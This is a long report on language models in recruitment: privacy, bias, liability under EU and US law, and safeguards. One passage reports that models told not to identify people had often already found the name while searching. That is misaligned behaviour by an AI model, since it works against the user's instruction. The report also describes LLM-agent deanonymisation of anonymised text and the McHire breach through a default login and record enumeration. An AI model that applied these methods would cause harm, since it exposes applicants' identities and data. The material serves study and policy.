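Language models remove most of the manual work of identifying people from anonymised text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, removed direct identifiers and gave the summaries to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers could check the answers because all 338 users had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn. People who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to identify.

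Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether masking names stops language models from identifying people. They generated 822 interviews about work, based on real people whose identities they knew, and asked models to name each person. The best models succeeded in 47 to 48% of cases. They then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews where models had identified the person. At least one model still identified the right person in 85.3% of the masked interviews.

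This figure does not apply directly to JobHop, because Wen and Li chose people who had published a good deal about themselves, and an interview reveals more than a list of occupation codes. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to identify people in JobHop or Djinni. The result is more relevant to an employer that deletes the name from a CV before sending it to an outside model, because the CV still shows where the person worked, when, and what they did.

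Telling the model not to identify anyone is a weak safeguard. In Wen and Li's tests, such an instruction cut the rate of successful identification from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, so the name could still be in the system's records.

### What a model can infer

A model can infer people's protected characteristics without knowing who they are. In *Beyond the Name*, nine models guessed the ethnic background behind 620 invented Australian CVs. The CVs had no names, listed the same language and differed only in a final section on community work, activities and interests. The models chose the correct group out of five 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

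These inferences hardly affected the models' own screening. Any shared difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The yes-or-no shortlisting test was less informative because most models accepted everyone. Even if the models do not discriminate unprompted, a recruiter could still ask one to sort applicants by background, and deleting names would not prevent this.

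Past-tense verbs in Ukrainian change with the speaker's gender, so the grammar of a profile can reveal its writer's gender. Drushchak and Romanyshyn estimate that this happens in about 47% of the Ukrainian-language profiles in the Djinni dataset.

Language models can also add clues to an applicant's gender that the applicant never gave. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had language models write German CVs from 30 real job-matching profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple statistical classifier could still reliably tell CVs written for men's names from those written for women's, because the models had described identical qualifications in slightly different words. CVs written for Turkish and German names were much harder to tell apart. An applicant who asks a chatbot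 to polish a CV may therefore reveal their gender even if the application is anonymised.

The same kind of inference can also help detect discrimination, so whether it is misuse depends on its purpose and safeguards. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, a study of American résumés, had to infer race from names to compare Black and white graduates. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to check for bias, under strict conditions.

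### Profiles that candidates never see

Some hiring tools use personal data from outside the documents a candidate submits. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) tested Humantic AI, a product that predicts personality from a CV. When a CV contained a link to the candidate's LinkedIn page, the profile Humantic AI produced showed a name, photograph and jobs that were on LinkedIn but not on the CV. The personality scores were often identical to those from LinkedIn alone, which suggests that the tool ignored the CV. A candidate who had deliberately left a photograph off the CV would not know that the recruiter was looking at one. Crystal, the other product audited, did not pull in LinkedIn data this way.

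Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited providers of AI recruitment tools. It reported in November 2024 that some tools collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build databases of potential candidates without those people's knowledge. Some inferred gender and ethnicity from names, and some let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations. In the US, a lawsuit accuses Eightfold AI of compiling hidden reports on applicants.

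### The McHire leak

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a login link for Paradox staff and logged in with "123456" as both username and password, as they recount in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh.

The account belonged to a test restaurant, so at first they saw no real applicants. They then applied for a job there and noticed that the website fetched their application by its number, which was close to 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, they received a stranger's name, email address, phone number and home address, because the server did not check whether the account was allowed to see that record. Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference.

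Carroll and Curry said they could have retrieved data on more than 64 million applicants. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox replied that most of the records were chats not tied to any candidate. The researchers had opened seven records and found personal data in five, which is the only applicant data anyone is known to have seen. According to the company, nobody else had used the account since 2019. Paradox has an interest in a low figure, but one person can apply several times and a chat can end before the applicant gives a name, so the number of people exposed was probably well below 64 million.

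The login stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed the problems. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said it held outside suppliers to high data protection standards. Yet the test account had existed for years, and Paradox had missed the flaw in its own security tests.

Krebs on Security (2025) reported another security weakness at Paradox, where malware on a developer's device stole hundreds of passwords in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox said that few of the stolen passwords still worked. The company had passed two recognised security audits in 2019, but told Krebs on Security that it did not hold contractors to its internal standards at the time.

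The access came through an old account and required no attack on a language model. A chatbot makes it easy to collect millions of applications in one place, where a single such account can expose them all. Deleting the account would have prevented this access, and deleting old applications would have limited the data exposed.

### What data protection law requires

The GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Consent is usually a poor basis in recruitment because applicants can hardly refuse if they want the job. Employers more often rely on needing the data for steps before a contract, or on a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against the applicant's interests.

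These duties also apply to information posted online. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined the company KASPR €240,000 over a tool that supplied contact details collected from LinkedIn. KASPR had taken details even from users who had restricted who could see them.

Purpose limitation means an organisation may not reuse data in ways incompatible with its reason for collecting it. Scientific research receives favourable treatment if there are suitable safeguards, which helps projects such as JobHop. The case for treating a project as research is weaker once anyone can download the data for any purpose.

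Data minimisation means using only the data a task needs. In the VietJobs pay experiment, for example, the models received only a few details of each job and nothing about any person. A firm that wants a pay estimate for an accountant does not need to send an applicant's name, date of birth or full CV.

These rules apply only to personal data, so they don't cover a dataset that is anonymous. The legal test considers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data may be personal for one holder and not for another. Anyone can hold a public file, and someone with a LinkedIn account and a few dollars to spend on an AI agent could try to identify the people in it, so a dataset that was anonymous ten years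 ago may no longer be.

EU law protects sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health and religion, more strictly than other personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection also covers information that reveals such a trait indirectly. A tool that infers an applicant's ethnicity from their surname is therefore likely to fall under the stricter rules, even if the applicant never stated it.

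Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

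Adding a person at the end does not always avoid Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only produced scores, while banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a portal that scores candidates for employers. If a model ranks a bookkeeper below the top 100 and no recruiter sees her name as a result, the ranking is in effect a decision, though the Court has not ruled on such a case. An Amsterdam appeal court similarly found in 2023 that staff involvement in Uber's dismissal of drivers was little more than symbolic.

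People also have a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can understand. Providing a complex formula is not enough. This requirement is hard to meet with a language model because its written justification may not reflect how it reached its answer.

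Britain has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, employers may fully automate most decisions that significantly affect applicants if they inform the applicant and offer human review and a way to contest the outcome. The older restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, so a British employer needs to know whether its tool infers ethnicity or health from a CV.

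## What does the law require of users?

Employers that use a language model to select people or set their pay have many legal duties, while a statistical office that uses the same model to count jobs has few beyond data protection. The EU's AI Act will add the most detailed duties for employers from 2 December 2027. Discrimination and equal pay laws already apply, whether an offer comes from a manager or a model. In the US, the federal government is withdrawing from enforcing one part of those laws, which leaves more enforcement to private lawsuits and the states.

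### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use one in their work. It covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most duties depend on what a system is for. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which are legal but heavily regulated.

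Point 4 of that list covers employment. Its first part concerns recruitment and selection, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Its second part includes decisions about terms of work, promotion and dismissal. Point 4 does not mention pay estimates, but pay is a term of work, so a system that an employer uses to decide what a particular person earns is very likely high-risk.

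Aggregate statistics are usually outside the list. When Cedefop counts advertisements for nurses, the code assigned to any one advertisement does not affect whether a nurse gains or loses a job. This would change if a statistical office passed individual codes to an employment service that used them to match job seekers with vacancies. A job seeker who asks a chatbot what salary to request has no duties either, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

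### Narrow tasks and profiling

A system for a listed use can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) lists narrow procedural tasks, improvements to finished human work, checks for patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. A program that converts CVs into one file format would probably be exempt.

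The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as their likely performance at work. Ranking candidates is profiling even if a recruiter makes the final choice. It is harder to decide whether assigning occupation codes is profiling. Coding a vacancy evaluates nobody. Coding a CV is part of how the system evaluates a candidate if the code determines who appears in a recruiter's search results, even though the task may look clerical. For example, an accountant coded as a bookkeeper can miss out on a job because of the code.

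The table gives the most natural reading of the rules for some common tasks. No court has yet ruled on any of them.

| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting advertisements by occupation | No | Not a listed use |
| Converting CVs into one format | Probably not | Narrow procedural task |
| Estimating pay for a vacancy, without data on any candidate | Probably not | Evaluates no one |
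| Ranking candidates by occupation code and skills | Yes | Selection, with profiling |
| Predicting the lowest offer a candidate would accept | Yes | Profiling that affects pay |

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified registration but kept both duties. National authorities can ask to see the provider's assessment.

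### The duties of a deployer

An employer that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to overrule the system. A manager given ten minutes to approve a list of five names would be unlikely to meet that standard. The employer must also ensure that the data it supplies are relevant and sufficiently representative, which it will struggle to show if it sends the model only the first page of each CV.

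Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and monitor how it works. If it presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and report the problem. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell applicants when it helps to make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. Public bodies, such as employment services, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but most private employers need not. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

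None of these duties sets a minimum accuracy or requires equal selection rates. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions and examine its training data for bias. The deployer must still judge whether, for example, a system that gets 60% of occupation codes right is good enough to decide who gets an interview.

### When a user becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a downstream user takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the new use is high-risk. The last case matters most for language models. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants has probably changed the chatbot's purpose, because the developer did not offer it as a recruitment system.

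That employer would need a risk management process, technical documentation, accuracy tests and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Few employers could manage this, so buying a finished recruitment product would usually be simpler. It is less clear whether a recruiter who pastes one CV into a chatbot becomes a provider. But a firm whose recruiters do this every day would struggle to argue that it has no such system.

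The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so Pham Dinh and colleagues could test pay prediction in the EU without a conformity assessment. But a company that trained a model on VietJobs and sold it to European employers for screening applicants would be a provider, and would have to document its training data, including the part that other language models extracted.

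### What applies now and what applies later

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The European Commission had proposed a date that depended on when the standards were available, but Parliament and the member states insisted on a fixed one (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

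Systems already on the EU market on 2 December 2027 are subject to these duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified. A vendor could therefore launch a ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the requirements. This gap may matter less for language models than for other software, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and that could well count as a significant change in design.

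Some rules already apply. Since February 2025 employers have been banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026 the provider of an AI interviewer has had to design it so that applicants know they are talking to a machine. Employers must also take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus removed the requirement to reach a particular level.

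### Using sensitive data to test for bias

An employer needs to know people's ethnicity to compare a model's errors across ethnic groups, but EU law restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, extends this exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

An organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data where possible, restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a expressly does not require deployers, or providers of other systems, to test for bias.

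Under these conditions, an employer could rarely justify using real people's ethnicity for a counterfactual test, because the test can use invented CVs with different names. The exception helps with a group error test, which needs data about real people. The GDPR does not treat sex or age as sensitive data, so testing for bias against women or older applicants needs only an ordinary legal basis.

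The exception permits the use of sensitive data, but most employers do not ask applicants about their ethnicity, and guessing it from names is unreliable. The ban on sharing this data could also make it harder to bring in an outside auditor.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which is using a neutral practice that harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both with respect to race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It applies to firms with at least 15 employees, so the family building firm in Columbus may be too small to be covered.

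An employer that gives a pay model the candidate's sex and offers a woman less as a result is treating her differently because of her sex. The fact that women earn less on average is no defence. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that it was unlawful for a pension scheme to charge women more because they live longer on average. The generalisation was true, but the Court held that the law protects individuals.

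The law is less straightforward for proxies such as first names. In *Bostock* (2020), the Supreme Court asked whether the employer would have made a different choice if the employee's sex had been different. An auditor who changes only the first name on a CV is testing nearly the same thing. However, disparate treatment normally requires intent, and an employer that did not know its model responded to names could deny intending to discriminate. That defence is weaker if the employer has seen the test results and continues to use the model.

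Disparate impact does not traditionally require intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high school diploma and an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither, and so excluded many Black workers. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
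2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose an employer's software rejects everyone it does not code as an accountant. It rejects 30 of 100 qualified women and 10 of 100 qualified men, so the pass rates are 70% and 90%, a ratio of 0.78. The employer can reply that accounting experience is relevant to the job, but the code is only a rough measure of that experience. An applicant could propose that a person check the 40 rejected CVs, which would take four hours at six minutes per CV. If this restored 24 women and 8 men, the pass rates would be 94% and 98%, a ratio of 0.96.

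### The federal retreat on disparate impact

The Justice Department now argues for a much narrower doctrine. On 9 June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent.

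According to the opinion, employers' selection practices are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative. Under these standards, the rejected accountants would probably lose. The employer could say that an occupation code is a rational way to shorten a list, and that the alternative is less effective because it requires four hours of checking.

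The Office of Legal Counsel worries that the traditional doctrine pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. The concern is partly justified, since an employer that raised one group's scores to equalise the results would break the law. But it applies less to remedies such as checking uncertain codes, which treat all applicants the same way.

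Former leaders of federal equal employment agencies have rejected the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long applied both parts of Title VII without finding a constitutional conflict. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence no other justice joined.

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. The opinion concerns Title VII, not the separate laws on age and disability. Constangy's *Disparate impact liability* says that courts still apply the traditional test.

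In practice, applicants can expect little federal help. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* describes an EEOC plan to close all pending disparate impact charges at the end of September 2025 and let claimants sue for themselves. The National Law Review found that the agency has also removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. Seyfarth reports that the EEOC's chair expects a future proposal to address the selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

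While the federal government opposes the disparate impact doctrine, states are reinforcing it. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that four states recently wrote the doctrine, the federal guidelines or both into their own law. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance on 17 September 2026 that the doctrine remains valid and enforceable.

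### Equal pay when a model suggests the offer

The federal Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work in the same establishment. Suppose the building firm hires two accountants for the same work and follows a model's advice to pay the man $72,000 and the woman $70,000. She needs to show only that she earns less for equal work, not that the firm intended to discriminate. The firm must then prove that the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of work, or some factor other than sex.

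Saying that the model recommended the lower figure does not identify such a factor. The firm would need to know which details produced that figure, and a language model's own explanation is poor evidence of this. If the cause was the woman's first name, the defence fails. If it was her previous salary, the outcome may depend on where she works, because federal appeal courts disagree about whether past pay can justify a difference.

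An employer also cannot justify unequal pay simply by saying that the estimate reflects the market. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the company had paid male night inspectors more than women who did the same work by day, partly because men would not accept the women's rate. The Supreme Court held that this did not justify the difference. An employer who relies on a model trained on past salaries may be making the same argument.

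Many states and cities also require employers to state a pay range in job advertisements, generally one they expect to pay. An employer can use a chatbot's range to help choose its own, but copying that range without intending to pay those amounts would not comply.

### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

The EU Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 gives applicants the right to know the starting pay or pay range early enough to have an informed negotiation. The range must be based on objective, gender-neutral criteria. Employers may not ask about past pay, and the directive's preamble adds that they should not otherwise try to obtain it. An employer that used a model to infer an applicant's last salary and make a low offer would defeat the purpose of that rule, even if it never asked the applicant.

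Workers can request their own pay level and the average pay of women and of men who do the same work or work of equal value. Employers with at least 150 workers must file their first pay-gap report by June 2027, and those with 100 to 149 by June 2031. If the gap in any category of workers is 5% or more, an employer that neither justifies it nor closes it within six months must review pay jointly with workers' representatives.

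An employer that followed estimates like those in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, which favoured men by 1 to 3%, could have a pay gap below 5% in every category and so never trigger a joint review. But the 5% threshold applies only to that review, and a woman paid 2% less for equal work can still claim the difference. If the employer has failed to meet its transparency duties, it must then prove that it did not discriminate, unless the failure was minor and clearly unintentional.

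Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law. Poland's rules on pay information for applicants took effect in December 2025, while the Dutch government announced that its law would not be ready before January 2027. The new duties bind private employers only once they are in national law. But workers have been able to rely directly on the EU treaties' guarantee of equal pay since a 1976 Court of Justice ruling, so a late national law does not make an unequal offer legal.

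### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be liable?

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports his allegation that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Applicants usually sue the employer, so the case raises the question of whether the vendor can be liable too.

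In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed much of the case to continue (summarised by the law firm Duane Morris). She decided that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. But she found it plausible that Workday was the employers' "agent", because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). On this reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets would not become an agent just because an employer used its product to sort applicants.

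The judge later gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She wrote that they were "alike in the central way that matters" because they had all allegedly had to compete against biased recommendations (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026). In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants in such cases, HR Dive reported.

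Her order of 22 June 2026 went further on California law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, even if its customers are not shown to be liable. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, the Act can also protect applicants who live and apply for jobs in other states, and having customers elsewhere does not by itself exempt a vendor.

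The same order allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the tools can detect medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery in a work history. A career break can therefore raise legal questions about disability as well as sex.

Maatman and colleagues explain that the judge also ruled for Workday on some points. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for how it hires its own staff. She did not decide whether either had merit, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

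No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. When a judge rules on a motion to dismiss, she assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Workday denies wrongdoing and told the press that its technology looks only at job qualifications. According to court filings cited by Sellers, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in the relevant period. That figure counts applications, not people, and doesn't show how many rejections followed an AI recommendation.

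If the agent theory succeeds at trial, applicants could sue the vendor as well as the employer, which remains responsible for its own hiring. The theory might also apply to pay. A company that publishes average salaries performs no task for a particular employer, but one whose software sets each candidate's offer might be an agent in the same sense as Workday.

### Kistler v. Eightfold: is a score a consumer report?

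In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a January 2026 complaint, two job applicants argue that the company's candidate scores are consumer reports (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026). If so, the scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law better known for regulating credit reports and background checks. The complaint does not allege discrimination.

Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold combines applications with data from outside sources, including social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and that a language model then scores each person from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". According to the complaint, employers typically look only at people with high scores, and applicants cannot see or correct the data. Eightfold has said that it does not scrape social media and that it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. No court has yet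 established which account is right.

The legal argument depends on two definitions. A consumer report is a communication bearing on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, among other things, that helps determine whether they are eligible for a job, credit or insurance. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. A score of 4 out of 5 for a named applicant fits the first definition fairly easily. It is harder to say whether Eightfold assembles information for others or merely runs software on behalf of each employer.

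The source of the data could decide this. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, advised that a developer could be a consumer reporting agency if its scores used data from other employers or public sources. The Bureau has since withdrawn that guidance, but Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) points out that the statute has not changed. The National Law Review identifies another possible defence for Eightfold, an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a person, but this would be difficult to use if the plaintiffs can prove their claims about outside data.

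If the plaintiffs win, employers would also have new duties. The FCRA requires an employer to tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and to get their written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. An accountant whom the software had coded as a bookkeeper could then see the mistake and dispute it without having to prove discrimination. Damages for wilful violations are $100 to $1,000 per person, so a vendor could face claims of $100 million to $1 billion for a million applicants.

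Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to federal court in March 2026, according to AI CERTs. Mills still described the theory as untested in October. An estimate of what a vacancy pays would not be a consumer report under any reading, because it contains nothing about a person. A prediction of the lowest salary a named applicant would accept, made using purchased data, looks much more like one.

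### City and state rules

The rules for an American employer depend heavily on location. The table shows the main AI rules in four places and whether they cover pay as well as selection.

| Place | Main rule | Covers pay decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, since 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, 10 business days' notice to candidates | No, only hiring and promotion |
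| Illinois, since January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, no use of postcodes as a proxy, notice that AI is in use | Yes |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice before use and an explanation after certain decisions | Yes |
| California, since October 2025 | Discrimination law applies to automated decisions, and employers must keep the records for four years | Yes |

New York City's law requires an audit but sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. In December 2025, the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. According to Mills, the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that uses a model only to set starting pay needs no audit under this law.

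Colorado has scaled back its rules the most. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. In May, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

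Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* notes that the new law still covers tools that employers use in decisions about hiring, promotion and compensation. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026) explains that developer and user share liability according to fault when a tool discriminates in breach of other laws. Employers therefore have good reason to record what the vendor told them and how they used the tool.

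California regulates through its existing laws. Under its civil rights rules, an employer's efforts to test for bias, or lack of them, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Separate privacy rules apply from January 2027 to larger businesses that let technology replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring or pay decisions. These businesses must give advance notice and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. Ogletree reports that the governor vetoed a wider-ranging bill in 2025 because he considered its restrictions too broad. The legislature passed a successor in August 2026, but it covers dismissal and discipline, not hiring or starting pay (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*).

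None of these four sets of rules would normally apply to the building firm in Ohio if it hires only locally.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it assigns duties according to whether a system's risk is high, medium or low. Most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply. A company that builds a recruitment tool from VietJobs must check whether the government's list of high-risk systems includes the tool. The Labour Code already requires equal pay for men and women who do work of equal value, so an employer could not justify offering a woman less by pointing to a model's estimate.

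### One pay model, three users

Suppose a company sells a model that estimates pay from a job's title, location and required experience. Users can also add a candidate's CV. The model estimates €3,800 a month for an accountant in one EU city. A statistical office, a job board and an employer all buy it in 2028, when the postponed duties apply.

The statistical office uses the model to fill in missing salaries before it calculates average advertised pay. This is not a high-risk use, so the office has none of the deployer duties described above. It must help its staff understand AI, follow data protection law if the advertisements contain names, and keep individual records confidential. It should also publish how many of the salaries are estimates.

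The job board shows "about €3,800, estimated" beside a vacancy that states no pay. Every visitor sees the same figure and the model receives no CV, so this use is probably not high-risk either. Consumer law still forbids the board from presenting the estimate as the employer's offer. If the board starts using CVs to decide which vacancies to show each person, that use is high-risk because it targets job advertisements and profiles people. If it also sells the system to employers under its own name, it becomes a provider.

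The employer could use the €3,800 only to check its pay range for the job. No one's CV would be involved, but the employer would still have to base the range on objective criteria and tell applicants what it is. Instead, it gives the model each finalist's CV and offers whatever pay the model returns, which is €3,800 for a man and €3,700 for a woman for the same work. This makes the employer a deployer of a high-risk system, so it must tell both applicants about the model, give a competent person the power to change the offer, and keep the logs.

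Even if the employer meets all these duties, the woman's offer is lawful only if the employer can justify the difference of €1,200 a year by something such as relevant experience. At 2.6%, the gap is too small to trigger a joint pay review. But once she is hired, she can ask for the average pay of the men and women who do her job, and claim the difference if the employer has no good reason for it.

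## Which safeguards work?

Telling a language model to be fair is the easiest safeguard to apply and one of the least reliable. Removing names improves privacy more than it improves equal treatment. The technical fix with the best test results changes how the model represents race and gender internally, but most employers cannot apply it. New York City's compulsory bias audits have covered few employers and often use poor data. Testing a system on an employer's own jobs and applicants can reveal problems that do not show up in a vendor's overall figures, so it matters who has to do the testing.

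### Who is responsible?

Pham Dinh and colleagues say only that "downstream users should still apply appropriate ethical and legal safeguards", and don't name any.

Responsibility for how a dataset is used can reasonably be left to its users. Researchers who publish a dataset cannot know whether a statistical office, a job board or a bank will download it. The user chooses the purpose, sets the cut-off score and can talk to the people it rejects. The user may also earn money from data that the researchers gave away. If researchers were responsible for every later use, fewer would publish, and languages with little public data, such as Vietnamese, would lose most.

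Some uses are easy to foresee. The VietJobs paper recommends the dataset for "recruitment modelling" and cites research showing that Vietnamese employers' demands about sex, age and looks affect the pay they offer. Training a pay model took the researchers one to two hours on a single graphics card, so it would have been a small extra task to add "male" or "female" to a few hundred job titles and check whether the pay estimates changed. If the developer doesn't run this test, every user has to, and small firms mostly won't.

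There is good reason to make commercial users pay for further tests, since they profit from the system, but a free release still needs basic ones. Each side should do the work it is better placed to do. A developer should remove contact details, measure errors in the data, run a first test for bias and state which uses the data cannot support. A user should test the system on its own applicants, supervise it and handle complaints. Users cannot do the developer's work themselves. For example, someone who downloads VietJobs cannot easily find out how often GPT-4o and Gemini misread a salary, because many of the original web pages will have gone.

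Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) explain in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that this division becomes harder to apply when several companies' products feed into one another. Suppose one vendor's program reads CVs and often misses part-time jobs, whoever held them. A second vendor's program ranks candidates by years of experience, and the employer interviews anyone with at least five. Each part gives the same result for the same input. But if more women than men have worked part-time, the whole system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Neither vendor sees the final result, and the employer cannot inspect either program.

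Sharma and Molamohammadi propose contracts that specify who corrects each kind of fault, how quickly and at whose expense. They have not tested this, and a small employer has little bargaining power over a large vendor, though it has the most before it signs. New York City's law makes the problem worse because it places every duty on the employer, while vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

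### Documentation and licences

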